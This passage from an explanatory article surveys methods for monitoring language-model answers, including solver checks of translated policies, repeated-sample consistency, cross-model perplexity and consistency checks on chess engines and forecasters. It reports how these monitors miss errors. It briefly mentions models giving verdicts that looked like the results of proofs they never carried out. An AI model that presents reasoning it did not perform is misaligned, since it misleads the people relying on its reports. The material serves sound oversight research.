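Contracts are harder to translate than logic puzzles. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested the general method, though not Amazon's product, on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Five language models had to decide whether a statement followed from a clause, contradicted it or did neither. Each model first answered directly, then translated the clause and statement into logic so that the Z3 solver could determine the answer.

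| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, solver | Wrongly judged to follow, direct answer | Wrongly judged to follow, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 75% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 60% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65% | 48% | 26% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 45% | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 42% | 30% | 11% |

The last two columns give the share of all examples that the method judged "follows" when the right verdict was "neither". For a monitor, these are wrong approvals. The solver reduced them for every model but raised overall accuracy only for Claude. Always choosing the most common verdict would have scored 48%, the same as the solver with Qwen's translations and higher than the solver with DeepSeek's or Llama's.

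Many of the solver's errors came from assumptions that nobody had written down. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer might infer that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement, but that follows logically only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. People also find it hard to decide which assumptions to allow, and Wang and colleagues' two annotators agreed on only 81% of examples.

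When the researchers asked the models to judge the formulas instead of using the solver, accuracy was higher for all five, reaching 83% for Claude. But the models sometimes gave verdicts that differed from the solver's without doing the formal reasoning, so these answers looked like the results of proofs that the models had never carried out.

### The guarantee covers only the formulas

A solver can prove that a claim follows from certain rules and facts. The chatbot's answer could still be wrong, because the proof doesn't show that the formulas match the written policy and the answer, or that the facts are true.

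Errors in the rules often involve exceptions. An and colleagues translated an airline's refund policy that denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, which contradicted the rule for passengers refused boarding. The system detected this contradiction, but there would have been none to detect if the translation had left out the exception altogether.

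Several hours of human review improved the airline's rules. In a test of 62 answers, 44 of them right, the number of right answers approved rose from 11 to 20, and the number of wrong answers approved fell from two to none. The reviewers had used some of these tests while correcting the rules, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

Errors in translating the answer are harder to prevent because every answer needs a new translation. A translation can have perfect syntax but the wrong meaning. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), one AI agent translated text into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. 87% of its statements passed Lean's checks, but only 58% were faithful to the original text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which 25% to 34% of translations into a language for planning an agent's actions had the right meaning.

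Newer models seem to make fewer such errors. *Beyond Compilation* also examined 54 translations from two more recent models, all rejected by an automated judge, and classified only four as translation errors.

A wrong translation can produce the same solver verdict as a correct one, for example when a "greater than" sign becomes "less than" without making the formulas contradictory. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often different methods score a correct translation above a wrong one with the same verdict, where guessing gives 50%. The solver's verdict alone scored 50%, because the verdicts were identical. A language model trained for the study to compare the translation with the original text scored 96%.

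That model learned to recognise translations equivalent to a reference formula, which may itself fail to capture the text's meaning. On a set of disputed cases, the researchers also asked a panel of language models what the text meant. The trained model scored 68% against the panel's majority view, while an ordinary language-model judge scored 78%.

The facts can also be false. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for whether the student has a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may approve the statement.

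Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a logic check can approve a misleading answer even when its facts are true and its proof is correct. If the shop's chatbot writes that unused goods can be returned within 10 days, the statement follows from the 30-day rule, but a customer will probably conclude that day 11 is too late.

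### Comparing independent translations

The usual way to deal with translation errors is to translate each answer several times and compare the results. Translations with different mistakes will disagree, and the monitor can then withhold a verdict. An and colleagues measured the effect of this method on the same 1,689 decisions.

| Method | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
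|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Language-model judge, no logic | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

Requiring all three translations to agree prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones, about nine for each error prevented. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. The judge in the last row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, approved far more right answers, and its approvals were about as reliable as those based on one translation. The strictest setting's main advantage is that it approved only 10 wrong answers, compared with the judge's 49.

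The translations' errors are not fully independent. With one translation, the system approved 4.8% of wrong answers. If three translations failed independently at that rate, all three would fail on about one wrong answer in 9,000. With three translations, the system approved one in 56. The three models may misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, and a faulty rule affects all of them because they share one set of rules.

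In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a language model to translate a legal rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They treat equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation, because both formulas can have the same wrong meaning. For example, if the first translation turns "within 30 days" into "after 30 days", the English version and the second formula will repeat the mistake.

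A comparison is more independent if it uses a translator that is not a language model. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) derives the possible meanings of a sentence from a hand-written English grammar and accepts a language model's formula only if it is equivalent to one of them. For "every student read a book", the grammar allows one meaning in which all the students read the same book and another in which they may have read different books.

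Clark and Katz tested this check on three sets of logic questions written in simple, regular English. Their system answered a question only if the check had accepted the formula for every sentence in it. All of its answers were right, but it answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the questions in the three sets. On the first set, they also tried letting the system use a formula the check had not accepted when a sentence had no accepted one. The system then answered 79% of the questions in that set correctly, but 12% of the answers it gave were wrong.

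## Comparing a language model's repeated answers

A monitor can compare a language model's answers the way the systems in the previous section compare translations. It sends the model the same question several times and raises an alarm if the answers disagree. This method needs no written rules, so it also works for questions that nobody has anticipated.

Repeated answers can reveal errors that a constraint misses. In the example from the first section, a woman born in 1950 graduated in 1972, and the wrong answer 1973 passed because it was plausible. But if the model answers 1973, 1971 and 1974 on three attempts, at least two of these answers must be wrong.

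### Why invented details vary

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities.

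*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the effect with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, because the training data probably mentioned Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities, so the model might continue with "carpenter" in one sample and "lawyer" in the next.

A model could avoid such errors by saying it doesn't know. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a common explanation for why models answer anyway is that their training rewards fluent answers more than abstaining.

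In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Their example is a model that sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names KRAS G12D instead.

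### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues' method checks a long answer sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes an answer at temperature 0.
2. The software sends the same request 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the original answer, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. The sentence's score is the average of these 20 values.

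If 15 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence, its score is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways of comparing the texts, including word statistics and automatically generated multiple-choice questions.

The test of the method used 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. All 1,908 sentences were labelled by hand, and only 27% were fully accurate. This makes high precision easy to achieve, since a monitor that flagged every sentence would have a precision of 73%.

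*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on these passages with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The score it used summarises precision over all levels of recall, much like the average precision used for object detectors. The method scored 0.92 with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen, compared with 0.73 for random guessing.

Step 3 has a weakness, which is that a sample can fail to support a true sentence just because it covers other topics. If one biography mentions a person's school and the other 20 describe only the person's career, the sentence about the school gets a high score even if it is true.

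### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' method applies most naturally to questions with short answers. It samples ten answers at temperature 1, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group when the question is about the capital of France. The main tests used GPT-3.5 to check which answers implied each other.

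The measure of spread is entropy. If P(c) is the probability of an answer in group c, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum covers all the groups. The original version calculates P(c) from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens. If these are unavailable, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose a model answers the question about the graduation year ten times. Five answers give 1972, three give 1973 and two give 1971. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. Other sets of ten answers give:

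| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten give 1972, in different words | 0 |
| Nine give 1972 and one gives 1973 | 0.33 |
| Five give 1972, three 1973 and two 1971 | 1.03 |
| All ten give different years | 2.30 |

The monitor raises an alarm if the entropy is above a chosen threshold. All answers to a question share one entropy score, so with a threshold of 1, the monitor would reject all ten answers in the third row, including the five that are right.

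The software can also group answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups and predicted a confabulation, although every answer was correct.

The researchers tested the method on five sets of questions with six models released in 2023. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats different wordings as different answers. Asking the model for the probability that its answer was true scored 0.70.

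For longer texts, they used GPT-4 to write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. A language model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Every new answer addresses the same point, so a true claim no longer looks suspicious just because other biographies leave it out.

### Five samples against stated confidence

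Asking a model how confident it is would take much less computation than sampling repeated answers. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether this works for the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. They compared several signals on trivia questions and school mathematics problems.

| Signal | Extra answers needed | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, mathematics |
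|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Length of the answer | None | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | Up to five | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The model's stated confidence was almost useless because it was about 99% nearly every time. A reader could not have spotted the errors from the text either. A classifier using 15 visible features, such as length and hedging words, reached an AUROC of only 0.55.

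The researchers then built a monitor that withholds an answer when the five samples disagree too much. They tested it on 103 factual questions, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Withheld | Given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong | 54 | 5 | 59 |
| Answer right | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Total | 74 | 29 | 103 |

The monitor caught 54 of 59 errors, a recall of 92%. Accuracy rose from 43% among all the answers to 83% among those it let through. But the monitor withheld 20 of the 44 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 45%, and left the user without an answer to almost three-quarters of the questions.

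The monitor did even better on 76 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. It cut the share that the model confidently answered from 75% to 3%. But these questions have no right answer to withhold, so this test could not reveal false alarms.

Each check requires five generations, which uses extra battery and adds delay on a phone. Pandey and colleagues suggest reserving the check for questions where an error would matter most.

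### Checking only the key facts

Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce the number of calls by checking particular facts instead of regenerating the whole answer. Suppose a language model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Their system, ConFactCheck, picks out names and numbers as key facts, and a small model writes a question about each one. The language model answers these questions separately. Its answer to the question about which years Argentina won is 1978, 1986 and 2022. Another model compares this answer with the original sentence and detects that the years don't match.

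If the facts match, the system also checks the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each point in the new answer. If these are nearly equal, the model could easily have produced something else, so the system flags the fact anyway. This check requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

ConFactCheck averaged 3.8 calls on one set of questions, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. It saved proportionally less time, taking 9.5 seconds with Llama 3.1 compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT. The table compares their accuracy using the same measure as for the biographies above.

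| Task | SelfCheckGPT, Llama / Qwen | ConFactCheck, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from web searches (NQ Open) | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Short factual questions (WebQA) | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| Biographies | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.85 |

ConFactCheck therefore needs less computation but is not consistently more accurate. It won three of the eight comparisons, tied one and lost four, including both on biographies. Asking about randomly chosen words instead of key facts (names and numbers) also made little difference, changing the scores on the three sets of questions by at most 0.02.

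Some of ConFactCheck's apparent false alarms are useful. In one case, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952. Construction lasted from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the answer because of the date, but the test counted the flag as a false alarm because the model had named the right building.

### Changing the wording or the context

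A monitor can also change the question slightly each time. Wrong answers may depend on the exact prompt, so small changes could reveal errors that repeating the same prompt would miss. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as one about tourists at an ancient castle before a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace. The monitor takes 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then measures how much the two sets differ.

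They compared this method with three others, and the table gives the average AUROC over 16 models.

| Task | Stated confidence | Same prompt repeated | Reworded prompt | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Long factual texts | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Programming | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Short, difficult factual questions | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
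| Common sense | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Adding a sentence worked best on every task, but it requires 60 answers per question and most of the gains were small. Rewording did slightly worse than repeating the same prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to rewordings that accidentally change the prompt's meaning, which can legitimately change the model's answer.

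All the methods did badly on statistics. Wu and colleagues found many statistics questions that the models often got wrong without changing their answers. They suggest that these questions trigger misconceptions the models share.

### Consistent errors

Such consistent errors are the main limit of comparing repeated answers. If all ten samples give 1973, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten gave 1972. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method isn't suited to these errors. Consistent errors can arise when a model learns a common misconception from its training data or makes the same reasoning mistake every time.

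Taking more samples helps only if the model's answers vary enough. If it gives a particular wrong answer half the time, the chance that ten samples all agree on it is about 0.1%. If it gives that answer 98% of the time, the chance is 82%, and with 20 samples it is still 67%. Even when one of ten samples differs, the entropy is only 0.33, which may be too low to trigger an alarm.

The five wrong answers that passed the monitor on Apple's model made up 17% of the answers a user would have received. They passed because the samples agreed closely enough on each of them.

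Agreement also depends on settings unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as temperature. At temperature 0, a model usually gives the same answer every time, so lowering the temperature would silence most alarms without correcting the errors behind them.

### Whether more consistent models make fewer mistakes

Developers could also use consistency to choose between models if it were a sign of accuracy. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, using 34 models and six sets of multiple-choice questions. They used GPT-4o mini to reword each question five times. On average, a model chose the same option for the original and all five rewordings of about 70% to 85% of the questions.

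Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Some small models probably picked the same option whatever the question was. Six of them had almost identical accuracies on every set, between 22% and 27%, as expected from a model that always picks the same one of four options.

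Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a less encouraging pattern in medicine. They measured whether a model's evaluation of its own output is consistent with that output. In one test, they asked a model to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer the changed question. A consistent model would choose "none of the above". They ran 3,951 such tests with ten models, covering 491 concepts.

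The medical part of the study used a collection of physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in realistic clinical cases. It measured how often each model repeated the mistakes related to a concept, such as triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), which gave 440 pairs of a model and a concept. After adjustment for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions, the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes.

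The size of the effect is uncertain. The coefficient of 1.116 describes how the odds of repeating a mistake change with consistency, which is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one model repeats 30% of the mistakes, the estimate predicts that another model, equally good at exam questions but 0.3 more consistent, would repeat about 37%. Given the margin of error around the coefficient (p = 0.036), that figure could be anywhere from just over 30% to 45%.

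The result depends on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.66), so a model's consistency on a concept did not predict whether it would make mistakes on that concept. The study is also observational and covers one selected set of mistakes.

One of the 12 consistency tests, which checks whether a model will approve an answer that it has supported with incomplete reasoning, accounts for much of the association. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would score as consistent on this test, and might also accept medical advice that lacks a necessary warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish this tendency from real consistency.

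The two studies don't contradict each other, because Lunardi and colleagues compared answers to reworded questions, while Mancoridis and Hitzig compared a model's output with its later judgement of that output. Both results are about which models are more reliable, but a monitor has to identify which of one model's answers are wrong. The AUROC figures for repeated sampling are more relevant for that purpose, and they are well above chance on most tasks. The medical result is a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, and not to rely on its review of its own work.

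### Asking a second model

A second model can catch a consistent error if it doesn't make the same mistake. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a cheap way to use one. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer but generates nothing. The software records the probability p that it assigns to each of the answer's T tokens and calculates its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the answer is:

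perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p)

If the answer is a single token, its perplexity is 2 when the second model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 100 when the probability is 0.01. In the paper's example, one model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, because the right year is 1941, and the high perplexity triggers an alarm.

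Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. They also compared methods that require different amounts of computation, using only pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate.

| Method | Extra work | Exam questions | Trivia | School mathematics |
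|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model if the answer is right | One reading | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model's perplexity | One reading | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Compare with the second model's own answer | One answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model | Ten answers and grouping | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The high score for comparing answers in mathematics is less useful than it looks. In several pairs, the second model solved 90% of the problems and the first fewer than 40%. Someone who can afford to run the stronger model on every question would do better to use its answers.

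A second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. If both learned the same misconception, both will give the wrong answer a high probability. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B on trivia questions that came with a source text, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge. On exam questions, second models of similar size from different families worked as well as much stronger ones, probably because their training differed. On trivia, a stronger second model did help.

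In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) combine several models with reworded prompts. Their system, Finch-Zk, collects ten answers and has another model, the judge, compare each with every sentence of the original response. Finch-Zk flags the whole response if the answers contradict any sentence strongly enough. They tested it on 847 responses that people had already checked for errors, drawn from various fields.

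| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges the response alone | 62% | 39% |
| GPT-4 judges it with retrieved documents | 64% | 51% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 74% | 54% |
| Finch-Zk with one model | 77% | 52% |
| Finch-Zk with several models | 84% | 53% |

Using several models reduced false alarms but hardly increased recall, the share of errors caught. Switching the judge to Llama 4 Scout made a larger difference, raising recall to about 80% but lowering precision to 72.5%. Many errors had therefore gone undetected because the original judge missed contradictions between answers, not because the answers all agreed.

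The comparisons are expensive because checking a ten-sentence response against ten answers requires 100 judgements. In a separate test with Claude 4 Sonnet, checking a response cost 36 times as much as generating it, compared with 29 times for SelfCheckGPT. A version that used three answers and had the judge assess all the sentences together cost eight times as much as generation. Goel and colleagues warn that agreement between models may reinforce biases they share. A later section shows how quickly such shared errors reduce the benefit of adding monitors.

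### Adding retrieved evidence

A retrieved document, such as the university's records in the graduation example, can reveal an error even if every model and every sample agrees on it. Retrieval can also help while the model is writing its answer. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), restricting a model to approved sources lets readers see where a claim comes from and makes it safer for the model to refuse when the sources don't contain an answer.

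Checking against retrieved documents adds other sources of error, because the search may find the wrong document, the document may be out of date, or the model may misread it. In Goel and colleagues' comparison, retrieved documents raised the share of wrong sentences that GPT-4 caught from 24% to 39%, with almost no change in precision. The methods that compared answers caught more than half of the wrong sentences, but their precision was only 41% to 46%, compared with 63% for GPT-4 with documents. A newer model than GPT-4 might make better use of the same documents.

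Farquhar and colleagues suggest using disagreement among a model's answers to decide when a system should search for evidence. This avoids searches on questions that the model answers reliably. But if the model repeats the same wrong answer, the system would not search, even though only outside evidence could reveal the mistake. Also checking a random sample of the consistent answers against outside evidence would catch some of these errors and help estimate how common they are.

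## Comparing answers to logically related questions

Repeating a question can't reveal an error the model makes every time, but asking a related question sometimes can. Suppose a model always answers that a woman graduated in 1973. A monitor could also ask how many years before 2000 she graduated. If the model answers 28, the two answers contradict each other, because 28 years before 2000 is 1972.

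Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form of such a check. If some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, then their true answers y₁, y₂, … must stand in a relation Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

In the example, P is that both questions are about the same graduation, and Q is that the year and the number of years add up to 2000. The monitor tests whether the model's answers satisfy Q. If they don't, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If the model had answered 27, both answers would have been wrong, but the monitor would have passed them because 1973 and 27 add up to 2000.

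The check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it suits outputs that people cannot verify. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives only 40% for the group stage, people can spot the contradiction without knowing Argentina's real chances.

### Metamorphic testing

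Fluri and colleagues took the idea from metamorphic testing, which Tsong Y. Chen and colleagues proposed for ordinary software in 1998. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), the method addresses the "oracle problem", which is that testers often can't determine the correct output. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.2 and for π − 1.2.

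Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2 using 36 relations. A typical relation is that paraphrasing the input should leave the output unchanged. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, with failure rates of up to 80% for individual relations.

Some of these failures are false alarms, because relations between sentences are rarely as exact as relations between numbers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a high rate of false alarms for such tests. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from the similarity measure the software used to compare answers.

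### Contradictions in a chess engine

Chess has exact rules, so a contradiction there is much harder to explain away. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that plays better than any human, which means that people can't simply look at a position and say whether Leela has judged it correctly. Leela rates each position from −1 (the player will lose) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player will win). Fluri and colleagues tested these ratings with four rules:

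- If the players swap positions, so that White gets Black's set-up and the reverse, the rating stays the same.
- If there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the rating.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change the rating.
- If a player makes the move that Leela recommends, the rating stays about the same.

The table gives the share of positions for which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

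| Rule | Positions tested | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Small gaps after a recommended move are not necessarily errors, because the result becomes more certain as the game goes on. A gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, so at least one of the two ratings must be badly wrong. This happened for about 120 of the 400,000 recommended moves.

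In one of these cases, the check found a real blunder by Leela, an engine that no human can beat. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had made the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Leela rates a position by searching through possible continuations, and a longer search makes it more consistent. But when Fluri and colleagues let it search eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also found failures of every rule in Stockfish, another leading engine that works differently.

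Testing random positions is an inefficient way to find rare errors, so for the rule about rotated and reflected boards, the researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest gaps. It found gaps above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random search. Two repeat runs found them in 0.2% and 0.08%. However, the genetic algorithm found fewer small gaps, with 8.9% of positions above 0.05 compared with 15.0% for random search. The low failure rates in the table therefore fairly describe ordinary use, but not what an attacker could find by looking for Leela's worst mistakes.

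### Legal decisions

The same approach works for decisions that people disagree about. Lawyers may argue about whether a suspect should get bail, but a suspect who is refused bail should not be granted it for having committed more crimes. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

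They also tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact seldom changed the prediction, but when they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. As with Leela, a search aimed at the model's weak points found far more inconsistencies than random testing.

### Scoring contradictory forecasts

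Forecasts are probabilities, so they can contradict each other to different degrees. Fluri and colleagues measured the size of each contradiction on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2. GPT-4's forecasts had contradictions above this level for 11% of questions paired with their opposites and 59% of question sets that tested Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities. Each rule had its own measure, though, so scores for different rules were not comparable.

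Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, solved this by measuring every contradiction in money. They imagine a trader who bets against the forecaster, and calculate how much the trader is certain to win whatever happens. This guaranteed profit, or arbitrage, is zero if the forecasts are consistent. They applied the score to ten rules, including these four:

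| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) |

Suppose one of two parties will win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. In the simplest kind of betting, a trader sells a ticket on each party for 60 cents and pays a dollar to the holder of the winning ticket. The trader takes in $1.20, pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents, whoever wins.

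Paleka and colleagues use a market in which trading moves the price, so the profit is smaller. A trader who moves the probability of an event from f to p earns ln p − ln f dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. The trader's best choice here is to move both parties from 0.6 to 0.5, which gives:

winning party: ln 0.5 − ln 0.6 = −0.18

losing party: ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 = 0.22

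The trader loses 18 cents on the winner and gains 22 on the loser, for a certain profit of 4 cents. For any forecast a of an event and forecast b of its opposite, the score is:

score = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With a = b = 0.6, both square roots are √0.24, or 0.49. They add up to 0.98, so the score is −2 ln 0.98 = 0.04. This is four times the 0.01 threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a violation. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01.

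The score penalizes the same gap more heavily when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, and forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110%, so both pairs miss 100% by ten points. But the first pair scores 0.057, more than five times as much as the second. This makes sense for most decisions, since there is a large practical difference between a 1% risk and an 11% risk.

### Which checks track accuracy

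A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but forecasters with fewer contradictions aren't necessarily more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested whether they are, using forecasters based on eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

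The table shows the correlation between the arbitrage score and the Brier score. A high positive number means that the forecasters with more contradictions were also less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Probability of "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
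| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional rule reached a correlation above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. Some of the other rules were almost useless as a sign of accuracy, possibly because they are easier to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

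Even the better correlations may partly reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on a standard set of exam questions correlated at 0.55 with its Brier score on the website questions and at 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for the ten rules together were only slightly higher. The researchers also tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%.

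How often a monitor raises an alarm also matters. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, exceeded the threshold on 58% of the negation pairs built from website questions. The forecasts in all of these pairs did contradict each other, but flagging more than half of all pairs does little to help a user find the worst forecasts. A higher threshold would be more practical.

### Correcting contradictory forecasts

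Instead of only raising an alarm, software can replace contradictory forecasts with the nearest consistent ones. For the two parties, this means moving 60/60 to 50/50. If party A then wins, the squared errors are:

| Forecast | Party A (wins) | Party B (loses) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% each | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 50% each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

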